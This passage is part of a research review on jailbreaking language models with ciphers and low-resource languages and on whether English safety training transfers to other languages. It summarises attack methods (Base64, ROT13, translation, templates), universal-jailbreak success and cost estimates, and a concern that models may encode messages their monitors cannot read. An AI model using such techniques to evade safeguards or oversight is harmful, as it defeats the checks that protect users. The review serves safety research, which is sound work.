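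These figures measure understanding and competence, not how often the models would refuse harmful requests. They suggest that u is higher in stronger models, which makes an attack more dangerous unless s falls. If two models have the same attack success rate, the one that keeps more of its ability in the cipher will give more useful answers to harmful requests, a difference the rate doesn't measure. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

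A model can decode a cipher almost perfectly and still answer harmful requests written in it. *Three Minds, One Legend* tested OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, and reported decoding separately from attack success. In one custom cipher, o4-mini recovered 99.62% of the requests and answered 27.48% unsafely. Decoding failures can therefore explain almost none of its safe outcomes. For 1,287 of the 1,583 requests (81.3%), at least one of the ciphers tested led to an unsafe answer.

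GPT-5's results in CipherBench show that a safety gap need not remain as models improve. Handa and colleagues argue that better reasoning makes newer models vulnerable to ciphers that older ones could not read. But GPT-5 gave no unsafe answers to requests encoded with word substitution, the cipher that had worked best on GPT-4o, even though it decoded more than half of them.

*MetaCipher* (2025) compared 12 models on 21 ciphers, using the 520 requests in AdvBench and enciphering only their harmful words. For every model without built-in reasoning, more than 93% of the requests succeeded with at least one cipher, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant reasoning model. This is evidence that some stronger models are safer against ciphers, but it doesn't show that reasoning is the cause, since the models also differed in their safety training. The 45% rate is still high, though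 the attacker could try all 21 ciphers on each request.

Results in low-resource languages are mixed even within one model family. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* tested Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on plain HarmBench requests. The 14B model was less safe than the 7B model in Swahili, which the 7B model knew poorly, but safer in Bengali and Telugu.

### Persuasion in plain language

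The main evidence that capability makes models safer comes from attacks that persuade a model instead of disguising the request. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested whether language models could talk other models into answering 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. The study used four automated methods on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The 29 targets ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training so that they wouldn't refuse to take part.

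More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. Panfilov and colleagues describe both trends by the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

They fitted a line for each target and used the median line to predict attack success:

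logit(attack success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

If the attacker and the target both score 50%, δ is zero and the predicted attack success rate is 31%. If the target scores 80% instead, δ is −1.39 and the predicted rate falls to 4%. On this basis, Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will become less effective once models surpass human capability.

A curve based on the target model's capability alone accounted for 83% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.83). But the calculation left out four early Llama models, which resisted attacks far better than their capability scores predicted. Llama 2 is known for refusing too much, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Safety training can thus make a weak model robust, and better safety training may also explain some of the robustness of stronger models.

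None of the four methods relied on encodings, so these results do not contradict those from ciphers. All but the weakest targets could presumably read the attacks, so u was already high and a stronger target could become safer by lowering s. With a cipher, greater capability also raises u, because a stronger model can read requests that a weaker one cannot. Attackers can also succeed without outwitting the model if they find a cipher that it can read and does not refuse, and a simple program can do the enciphering. The forecast about human attackers therefore may not apply to ciphers.

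Comparisons between separate models risk confusing the effects of capability with those of training. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced this problem by comparing different depths of the same network, which had been adapted so that it could stop at an early layer and answer from there. In one network, the shallowest version was the least capable and the hardest to jailbreak, while the full model was the most capable and the easiest to jailbreak. In Llama 2 7B, however, the shallow version was also highly vulnerable. The attack used character strings found by automated search rather than encodings, but the results show that the relation between capability and robustness can differ between networks even when the training method is the same.

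### Differences between developers

Tests of commercial systems suggest that capability matters less than the work developers put into their defences. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to human attackers in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Xander Davies says more capable models tended to be slightly more robust.

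This relationship is much weaker than the one Panfilov and colleagues found. People in a competition can invent new approaches, whereas the automated attackers used four fixed methods and were less capable than the strongest targets. Panfilov and colleagues also included some very weak models, and a wider range of capability makes a trend easier to detect.

Developers' efforts had a larger effect. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took about ten minutes to jailbreak the older system and more than seven hours to jailbreak the newer one, in both cases with a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests. AISI credits this kind of progress to added safeguards, including filters and deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules. It had still found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by then. It warns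 that a more capable system may be easier to attack if it can communicate in a language or encoding that its monitor cannot interpret, which is the failure of parity that Wei and colleagues had predicted.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., July 2026) found even larger differences between developers. It tested four leading models against 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed combinations of attack techniques, drawn from 67 known techniques that included Base64, ROT13 and translation. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

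| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker choosing combinations of techniques at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it puts the cost above $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists among the combinations at all. GPT-4 could already read Base64 in 2023, so an inability to read it cannot explain these differences. They may come from safety training, filters around the models, or both. The estimates also cover many techniques besides encodings, so they don't show how well each model refuses encoded requests.

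Timm and colleagues tested two models from the same developer, Grok 4.3 and the newer Grok 4.5. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. The random combinations also produced more overall on Grok 4.5. If greater capability alone had made the model safer, the other areas should have improved too.

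## Experiments with English-only safety training, tested in other languages

Several groups have trained models on English safety data and measured how the models' behaviour changed in other languages. Tests of finished models can reveal a gap between languages, but they can't isolate the effect of English safety training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably. As evidence, it cites the 2023 tests of GPT-4 by Yong and colleagues, who did not know which languages OpenAI had used in safety training. The results of the training experiments are more mixed.

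### Circuit breakers in six languages

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then translated HarmBench requests into six languages with Google Translate and translated the replies back into English for grading. They don't state the language of their training data, but it was almost certainly English. A model wrote the harmful examples, the harmless ones came mainly from two public English collections, and the researchers don't mention translating any of it.

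The English column below gives the rate for plain requests, and the mean leaves English out.

| Attack success rate (%) | English | Mandarin | Italian | Ukrainian | Thai | Zulu | Guarani | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 57.8 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 14.5 | 34.1 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 16.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
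| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 4.9 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 12.4 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 21.1 | 22.4 | 4.6 | 16.2 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Most of the benefit carried over to the better-resourced languages. Circuit breakers removed 92% of Mistral's unsafe answers in English and 85% in Mandarin. On Llama 3 they removed 90% in English and 87% in Mandarin. The smallest reduction was 59%, for Mistral in Thai.

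Attacks on the original Mistral succeeded much less often in Zulu and Guarani (10.5% on average) than in Mandarin and Italian (50.7%). This is the reverse of what Yong and colleagues found with GPT-4, and Zou and colleagues do not explain it. Mistral probably did not understand the Zulu and Guarani requests. It had almost no refusal training and answered most harmful requests in English, so it is unlikely to have recognized and refused them in Zulu. If it refused Zulu requests no more often than English ones, it gave a clear reply to at most 11% of them (6.6 divided by 57.8). Its low attack success rates in Zulu before and after training are therefore very weak evidence about whether safety carried over.

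The percentages imply about 240 requests per language. Llama 3's unsafe answers in Zulu fell from about 11 to 7, which could be chance. The drop in Guarani, from about 39 to 12, is better evidence.

The row for adversarial training describes R2D2, a separate version of Mistral, so it does not compare the same model before and after training. R2D2's developers trained it against one automated attack, which appends strings of characters to a request. It gave more unsafe answers in English than in any of the six other languages. It also refused 10.6% of harmless English requests, compared with 2.0% for the original Mistral, and scored lower on a test of chat quality. Some of its apparent safety in other languages may come from general caution or weaker replies.

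Circuit breakers often make a model respond to harmful requests with gibberish, as intended. But Zou and colleagues checked for excessive refusals only on English conversations, so their results do not show whether the modified models could still answer a harmless question in Thai.

### Latent adversarial training on Llama 2

Dunca and colleagues' MULBERE experiment is a more direct test, because it compares English-only training with multilingual training on the same model. They started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse. They gave one version latent adversarial training in English, and two others latent adversarial training in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, one language after another. After each round, they used chat data in English for the first version and one of the multilingual versions, and in several languages for the other multilingual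 version. Asterisks mark languages not used in any version's adversarial training.

| Attack success rate (%) | Original | English-only | Multilingual, multilingual chat | Multilingual, English chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Spanish | 4.5 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Mandarin* | 5.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Korean | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Arabic | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
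| Greek* | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Vietnamese* | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Swahili | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Amharic | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

English-only training raised the attack success rate in English, Spanish, Mandarin and, very slightly, Swahili. It lowered the rate in the other five languages, and the mean fell a little.

Dunca and colleagues present the increases as a warning against training in one language. They suggest that the model overfitted to English jailbreaks, learning narrow patterns that left it more vulnerable to other attacks. But a model that had overfitted to English should be safest in English, and the rate rose most in English. The largest fall was in Greek, which was not in the training data.

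The model may have overfit to something other than language. The training prompts were attempted jailbreaks and the test prompts were direct requests, so it may have learned to resist one style of prompt and become less resistant to another. The chat data could also have weakened its refusals. Dunca and colleagues note that further fine-tuning easily undoes safety training.

Chance alone could explain much of the pattern. The test used 100 requests per language, so the increase in English amounts to about two more unsafe answers. Five unsafe answers in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. The study had the judge grade the replies 20 times, which reduces noise from the judge but not from the choice of requests.

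The figures for Swahili and Amharic are almost meaningless. The judge is inaccurate in both languages. The program that translated the test requests also often produced nonsense when Dunca and colleagues used it to translate chat data into lower-resource languages.

The multilingual versions did better, including in the three held-out languages. With English chat data, the mean rate in those languages fell from 5.7% to 0.8%. With multilingual chat data, it fell only to 3.0%, and Mandarin did not improve, which Dunca and colleagues attribute to poor translations in the chat data. Their headline reduction of 75% matches the nine-language mean for the version with English chat data, compared with 53% for the version with multilingual chat data.

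This comparison cannot separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more training, because the multilingual versions went through six rounds of adversarial training and the English-only version went through one. Six rounds on English data would have been a fairer control.

### Refusal training from a model without safeguards

Llama 2 Chat already gave few unsafe answers, so further training could reduce them only a little. Shen and colleagues instead started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had received no safety training. They fine-tuned it on ethical replies from a public preference dataset, in English alone, in Kamba (a language of Kenya) alone, or in ten languages together. They also tried reinforcement learning. The table gives their harmful rate (*s*), with averages calculated from their results for individual languages.

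| Harmful rate | English | Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, French | Mongolian, Kamba, Igbo, Hausa, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| English fine-tuning | 43% | 71% | 80% |
| English reinforcement learning | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Kamba fine-tuning | 79% | 74% | 81% |

English-only safety fine-tuning halved the rate of harmful responses in English but barely changed it in other languages. In French, the rate rose from 70% to 76%. This is the clearest failure of transfer among the training experiments, and it affected high-resource languages too.

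Safety fine-tuning in Kamba failed even when the model was tested in Kamba, where the rate of harmful responses went from 74% to 75%. A mismatch between training and test languages therefore does not alone explain the failures in low-resource languages. This fits the view that the model had seen too little of these languages in pretraining to learn from safety data written in them.

In the five low-resource languages, about three quarters of the model's replies were irrelevant and about 5% were refusals, both before and after English fine-tuning. In English, the same training raised refusals from about 4% to 26%, mostly in place of irrelevant replies. Unsafe answers fell only from 22% to 19%, so the training hardly improved safety even in English, as measured by attack success rate.

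Later papers more often quote Shen and colleagues' result for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, which is that Meta's training lowered the harmful rate by about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. These figures are percentage points, and the first is wrong because it was calculated by subtracting the final rate in high-resource languages from the starting rate in low-resource ones. The rate actually fell by 41.8 points in high-resource languages (from 77.4% to 35.6%) and 23.4 points in low-resource ones (from 80.4% to 57.0%). Faruna repeats the 45% and 20% but credits them to Deng and colleagues.

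This result also doesn't isolate the effect of English training, because Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data contained. The absolute rates are doubtful too. The chat version's 30% harmful rate in English implies an attack success rate of about 27%, whereas Dunca and colleagues measured 4.7% for the same model with HarmBench requests. Shen and colleagues gave their judge a rubric that counted any on-topic engagement as harmful, which may account for part of the difference.

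### Preference training against toxic text

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, teaches a model from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It does this without a separate reward model. For prompt x, preferred reply a and rejected reply b, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from π₀, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of a relative to b. Refusal training only shows the model what to write, whereas DPO also shows it what to avoid.

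Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They then gave the models the openings of toxic passages in 17 languages and had them write 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before | After English DPO |
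|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The training worked across languages in all six models. The reductions were smaller in the larger models, probably because Li and colleagues updated less than 2% of those models' parameters to save computation.

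English-only training reduced mGPT's toxicity most in languages close to English, such as Spanish, Dutch and German, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in the model's pretraining. Li and colleagues measured how accurately the model's internal representation of a sentence could be used to find its English translation. This accuracy correlated strongly with the fall in toxicity (r = 0.73). English training apparently helps another language more when the model represents the two languages more similarly.

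None of the 17 languages was low-resource, because the tool that scored toxicity did not support any low-resource languages. The task also differs from refusing a harmful request, because a model can make a hateful passage less toxic by choosing milder words, without recognizing that a request is harmful. Li and colleagues contrast their result with the limited transfer that earlier studies found for refusals.

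### Preference training for refusals

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used DPO to train refusal in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that no longer tended to refuse. Other developers had removed that tendency by deleting the direction in the models' activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Each training pair consisted of a refusal and a harmful answer. The test had 1,400 requests in each of 12 European languages. The paper classes Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, though all six have far more text available than Zulu or Guarani.

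| Training data (number of pairs) | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 8B, all | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource | 70B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 67.9% |
| English (2,889) | 1.8% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 9.1% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages (17,334) | 2.6% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| All except English (31,779) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
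| All 12 languages (34,668) | 1.1% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues found that training on English pairs alone removed 96% of unsafe answers from the smaller, 8B model. It also worked better on average than training on a dataset 12 times the size that covered every language. When they trained the 8B model on one language at a time, English gave the lowest attack success rates across languages, and Latvian and Lithuanian transferred worst to the others. These results suggest that English-only training was sufficient for the 8B model, although the paper's abstract describes it as insufficient.

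The abstract's description fits the 70B model better. After English-only training, that model answered 0.05% of requests unsafely in English but 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian figure to 1.5%. The multilingual dataset was also larger, so some of this improvement may come from the additional examples.

After the same English-only safety training, the larger model was safer than the smaller one in English but less safe in low-resource languages. Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern for a more capable model. But the pattern appeared in only one pair of models, and it disappeared when the training covered all 12 languages.

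Meta had originally trained these models to refuse harmful requests, possibly in several languages, so English DPO might have restored an old ability instead of creating a new one. Restoration can't be the whole explanation, though, because the retrained 8B model was safer in some languages than Meta's original. In Latvian, the original answered 34.6% of the requests unsafely, compared with 6.2% for the retrained model. However, the retrained model had an advantage because its training requests covered the same 14 categories of harm and ten styles of attack as the test requests.

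All the training pairs also taught the model to refuse, so it could have become more cautious about everything. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested general knowledge in several languages, which would reveal serious damage to the model. But knowledge questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so a model could answer them normally and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also suggests that safety training transfers partially across languages. Safety training on high-resource languages alone consistently did worse than the paper's own method, which also used data in other languages, but the version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way answered just 1.16% of translated AdvBench requests.

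### Recent open models in 60 languages

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested newer open models on HarmBench requests in up to 60 languages. The models' developers chose the safety training, so their study is not a controlled experiment.

| Model | Unsafe in English | Unsafe when translated | Harmless requests refused |
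|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

Olmo 3.1 is the most informative case because its developer publishes training data. The recipe for the closely related Olmo 3 Think lists safety and multilingual prompts in separate categories, which suggests that little of its safety data is multilingual. Olmo 3.1 refused or otherwise failed to answer every harmful request in English, but gave unsafe answers to about one in seven translated ones. If its recipe was similar, these results show that a modern model can still give unsafe answers in other languages after mostly English safety training.

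The translated versions also replaced the harmful terms in each request, so translation was not the only change. But paraphrasing the HarmBench requests did not make them more successful, so rewording probably did not cause the whole gap.

Qwen3.5 was almost equally safe in English and in translation without refusing many harmless requests. GPT-OSS was just as safe but refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. These requests closely resembled harmful ones, and human reviewers agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time, so some of the refusals were probably reasonable. The results cannot show whether English or multilingual training made the models safe, because the test did not identify either model's training languages.

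### How far English training carries over

The table compares the experiments by the proportion of unsafe answers that training removed. MULBERE is excluded because its counts are too small. The figures for Shen and colleagues are reductions in the harmful rate, and the rest are reductions in the attack success rate.

| Training | English | Other high-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
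|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B (Shen and colleagues) | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers, Mistral 7B (Zou and colleagues) | 92% | 86% | 63% |
| Circuit breakers, Llama 3 8B (Zou and colleagues) | 90% | 86% | 62% |
| DPO, Llama 3.1 8B (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| DPO, Llama 3.1 70B (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | over 99% | 98% | 87% |

The benefit shrinks from left to right in every row, but by very different amounts. English training can make a model much safer in Mandarin, Italian or Latvian, which contradicts a strict version of mismatched generalization, in which a model refuses only in the languages of its safety training. The gradual decline fits better with Li and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on how closely a model's representation of a language matches its representation of English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced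 Languages?* (2026) also reports evidence from activations that refusal transfers between some languages but not others.

The poor transfer in Llama 2 has several possible causes. Shen and colleagues' model followed few instructions in any language, had no earlier safety training, and was trained only on good replies. The models in the DPO experiments knew the test languages better, had once refused harmful requests, and were also trained on harmful answers as examples of what to avoid. None of these experiments changes one factor while holding the others fixed.

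The evidence is thinnest for the languages in which GPT-4 failed most often in 2023. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B seldom gave relevant replies in such languages, so they were not a good test of refusal. The "low-resource" languages in the DPO experiments were all European languages that Llama 3.1 could use. A better test would give English-only safety training to a model that is fluent in Zulu or Hausa and has never learned to refuse, then count refusals separately from irrelevant replies.

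Most of these experiments also used direct requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues included ten styles of attack, but the same styles appeared in training. Claude Sonnet 4 refused direct requests about equally well across languages but became easier to jailbreak outside English when an attacker added a template. Good transfer on direct requests may therefore overstate how well English training protects a model against someone who combines translation with another technique.

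## Experiments that add other languages to safety training

Developers can add safety data in other languages where English safety training is not enough, but little such data exists. Early experiments used machine-translated English examples. Newer methods use the model's behaviour in English as the standard for its other languages. Multilingual training can work well, as it did in Dunca and colleagues' MULBERE experiment, but it has also made some models less safe.

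### Translated examples: Self-Defence

Deng and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model could write its own multilingual safety data. In their method, Self-Defence, the developer supplies a few English examples, the model generates more and translates them all, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the result. They tested it on ChatGPT with 50 English pairs of prompts and replies. About 15 pairs dealt with unsafe requests, and the rest were ordinary. Translating them into nine other languages brought the total to 500 pairs.

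On MultiJail, training with about 150 safety examples cut the average unsafe rate in the nine languages from 10.2% to 4.0% for plain requests, a drop of about three fifths. With an English role-play jailbreak added, the rate fell from 80.9% to 60.0%, a drop of only about a quarter. All nine languages were in the training data, so the test provides no evidence about other languages.

As Deng and colleagues raised the share of safety examples from zero to 100%, the model became safer but less accurate on two multilingual tests of reasoning and common sense. They suspected the accuracy fell because the refusals were too brief, and suggested longer replies that explain why a request is unsafe.

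### Matching the English reward gap

A model trained on machine translations also learns from their mistakes. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to reduce this problem by taking part of the training signal from English. They measure how strongly a model prefers a safe answer a to an unsafe answer b with the reward gap:

gap = log π(a|x) / |a| − log π(b|x) / |b|,

where π(a|x) is the probability the model gives to answer a after request x, and |a| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. This means that the model gave a typical token of the safe answer 4.9 times the probability of a typical token of the unsafe answer in English, but only 1.05 times in Swahili.

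MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, trains the model to minimize

(β × gap in the target language − original gap in English)² + ‖h − h₀‖².

The first term moves the target language's gap towards the English gap for the same request, with β as a scaling factor. In the second term, h is the model's internal representation of the English request and h₀ is the original model's, so this term discourages changes to how the model handles English.

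Zhao and colleagues started with 100 harmful English requests. They paired the model's own refusal of each request with an unsafe answer from a public dataset, then used Google Translate to produce versions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They trained three models on the resulting 700 pairs and tested them on MultiJail. They counted every reply except a relevant refusal as a failure, so nonsensical replies raise the failure rate.

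| Average failure rate on MultiJail | Before | After DPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 14.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.0% | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 36.0% | 30.3% |

The training method mattered as much as the data. On Llama 3.1 in Swahili, MPO cut the failure rate from 37.8% to 10.8%, while DPO only cut it to 37.1%. Zhao and colleagues ran nine standard methods on the same 700 pairs. Two of them made Llama 3.1 worse on average, and one of those two raised its failure rate to 44.2%.

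After MPO, Qwen2.5 still failed on 92.4% of Swahili requests, down from 98.1%. The model could barely follow instructions in Swahili, scoring 2.4 out of 10 on a chat test, and many of its failures were irrelevant replies.

MPO had little effect on usefulness. Llama 3.1's average chat-test score across seven languages rose from 5.17 to 5.25, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 48.5% to 47.9%. These tests, like those in Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiment, would not reveal excessive refusals.

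Zhao and colleagues conclude that the English gap is a uniquely good signal, but their own results suggest otherwise. They replaced it with a fixed number, the same for every request:

| Target gap | Average failure rate | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 5.17 |
| 0.1 | 56.9% | 4.82 |
| 0.5 | 21.2% | 5.09 |
| 1.0 | 7.2% | 4.99 |
| 1.58 (the English average) | 5.1% | 5.17 |
| 2.0 | 2.1% | 4.47 |
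| English gap for each request | 6.0% | 5.25 |

A fixed target of 1.58 worked about as well as using each request's English gap. The size of the target mattered most. The squared loss lowers gaps that are above the target as well as raising those below it, so a target of 0.1 made the model less safe. This also explains why the failure rate rose to 58.2% when the target was the Bengali gap, which averaged 0.04. MPO may therefore work more by training the model to prefer refusals by a set amount than by transferring knowledge from English.

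Every language that Zhao and colleagues tested on its own was also in the training data. They did test prompts that combine up to ten languages, and MPO reduced Llama 3.1's failure rate on these from 18.1% to 1.6%.

### Multilingual Self-Distillation

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model using only harmful requests and their translations, which avoids the problem of translating example answers. The method uses two copies of the model. For a request in Bengali, for example, the student copy receives only the Bengali text. The teacher copy also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, while the teacher stays fixed.

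For a reply of L tokens, the loss is

(1/L) Σₜ wₜ Σᵥ S(v) log(S(v) / T(v)),

where S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at position t. The inner sum is zero when the two agree. The weight wₜ concentrates training on the tokens that decide whether the reply is a refusal. It is the product of the teacher's certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probability that the student gives to anything other than the teacher's first choice. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives its first choice a 20% chance, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 before rescaling. If the student gives it a 95% chance, the weight is only 0.045.

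Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and also tested on Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. They counted failures the same way as Zhao and colleagues. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B on MultiJail, with averages calculated from their figures. In the self-distillation row, the student wrote the replies used in training.

| Llama 3 8B | Failures, trained languages | Failures, held-out languages | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
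|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.7% | 28.9% | 48.2% | 56.0% |
| Refusal training | 4.0% | 11.5% | 17.7% | 20.8% |
| DPO | 3.2% | 11.9% | 41.5% | 53.1% |
| MPO | 11.5% | 12.1% | 47.9% | 54.3% |
| Self-distillation | 1.3% | 2.5% | 48.2% | 58.1% |

All four methods reduced failures in languages outside the training data, but refusal training severely damaged the model, whose score on the multiple-choice knowledge test fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Self-distillation reduced failures the most and preserved both scores. MPO did worse here than in Zhao and colleagues' own tests and even raised failures slightly in the trained languages. Qin and colleagues used a different model and different training requests, and they may have tuned MPO less carefully than their own method.

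The usefulness result depends on the full method. When the teacher was given the English request but no instruction to reason in English, Llama 3's arithmetic score fell to 16.0%. The knowledge and arithmetic tests also would not detect excessive refusals.

In Swahili, a held-out language, Llama 3's failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Qwen3 8B improved much less, from 94.9% to 63.8%, with the version in which the teacher writes the replies. After training, 57.1% of its replies were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on the same requests and found that 87% of its Swahili replies were invalid before any training. If that was also true here, the share of valid replies rose from about 13% to 43%, and the share of those valid replies that were unsafe fell from about 60% to 16%. The model's weak Swahili still limited the benefit of training.

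Self-distillation can only pass on safety that the model already has. Qin and colleagues note that the method requires strong safeguards in English or another well-covered language, and good translations of the requests. Lemofouet and colleagues review another method, which trains a model to represent the same request similarly in every language. Like self-distillation, it needs no replies in the target languages.

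The main comparisons in both studies are between methods trained on the same languages, so they do not show how much training on English alone would have achieved. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that English-only DPO was enough for an 8B model in European languages.

### When copying refusals made models less safe

Zhang and colleagues used a more familiar method and got the opposite result. They sent OpenAI's o1-mini 28,190 prompts in ten languages from XSafety, a multilingual safety dataset. They then fine-tuned three smaller open models to reproduce o1-mini's replies, a process called distillation. o1-mini seemed a good teacher because, by their measure, it gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of MultiJail requests, a lower rate than any of the three smaller models.

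The table gives the attack success rate on MultiJail and accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The last column in each group shows models trained only on o1-mini's simple refusals.

| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, all replies | Unsafe, simple refusals | Maths, before | Maths, all replies | Maths, simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
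| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |

Gemma's attack success rate rose by 16.6 percentage points. The increases for Gemma and Qwen3 persisted when the researchers repeated the training, but the increase for Llama 3 did not. Llama 3's attack success rate averaged 12.4% over four runs, almost exactly its original rate, although its share of safe replies fell because more replies were invalid. Attack success rates also rose in three larger models, by 8.4 points in Llama 2 13B, 6.8 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 in Qwen3 14B.

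Most of the original training had updated only about 0.5% of each model's parameters, but updating all of Gemma's parameters gave a similar rate of 19.8%. Changing the learning rate or the length of training did not help either.

The training data contained no Swahili or Javanese, and results in these languages differed between models. After training, Qwen3 produced fewer invalid replies in Swahili, but its unsafe replies rose by about as much, so it had become more fluent without learning to refuse. Llama 3 became slightly safer in both languages, and in Javanese many of its formerly invalid replies became safe ones.

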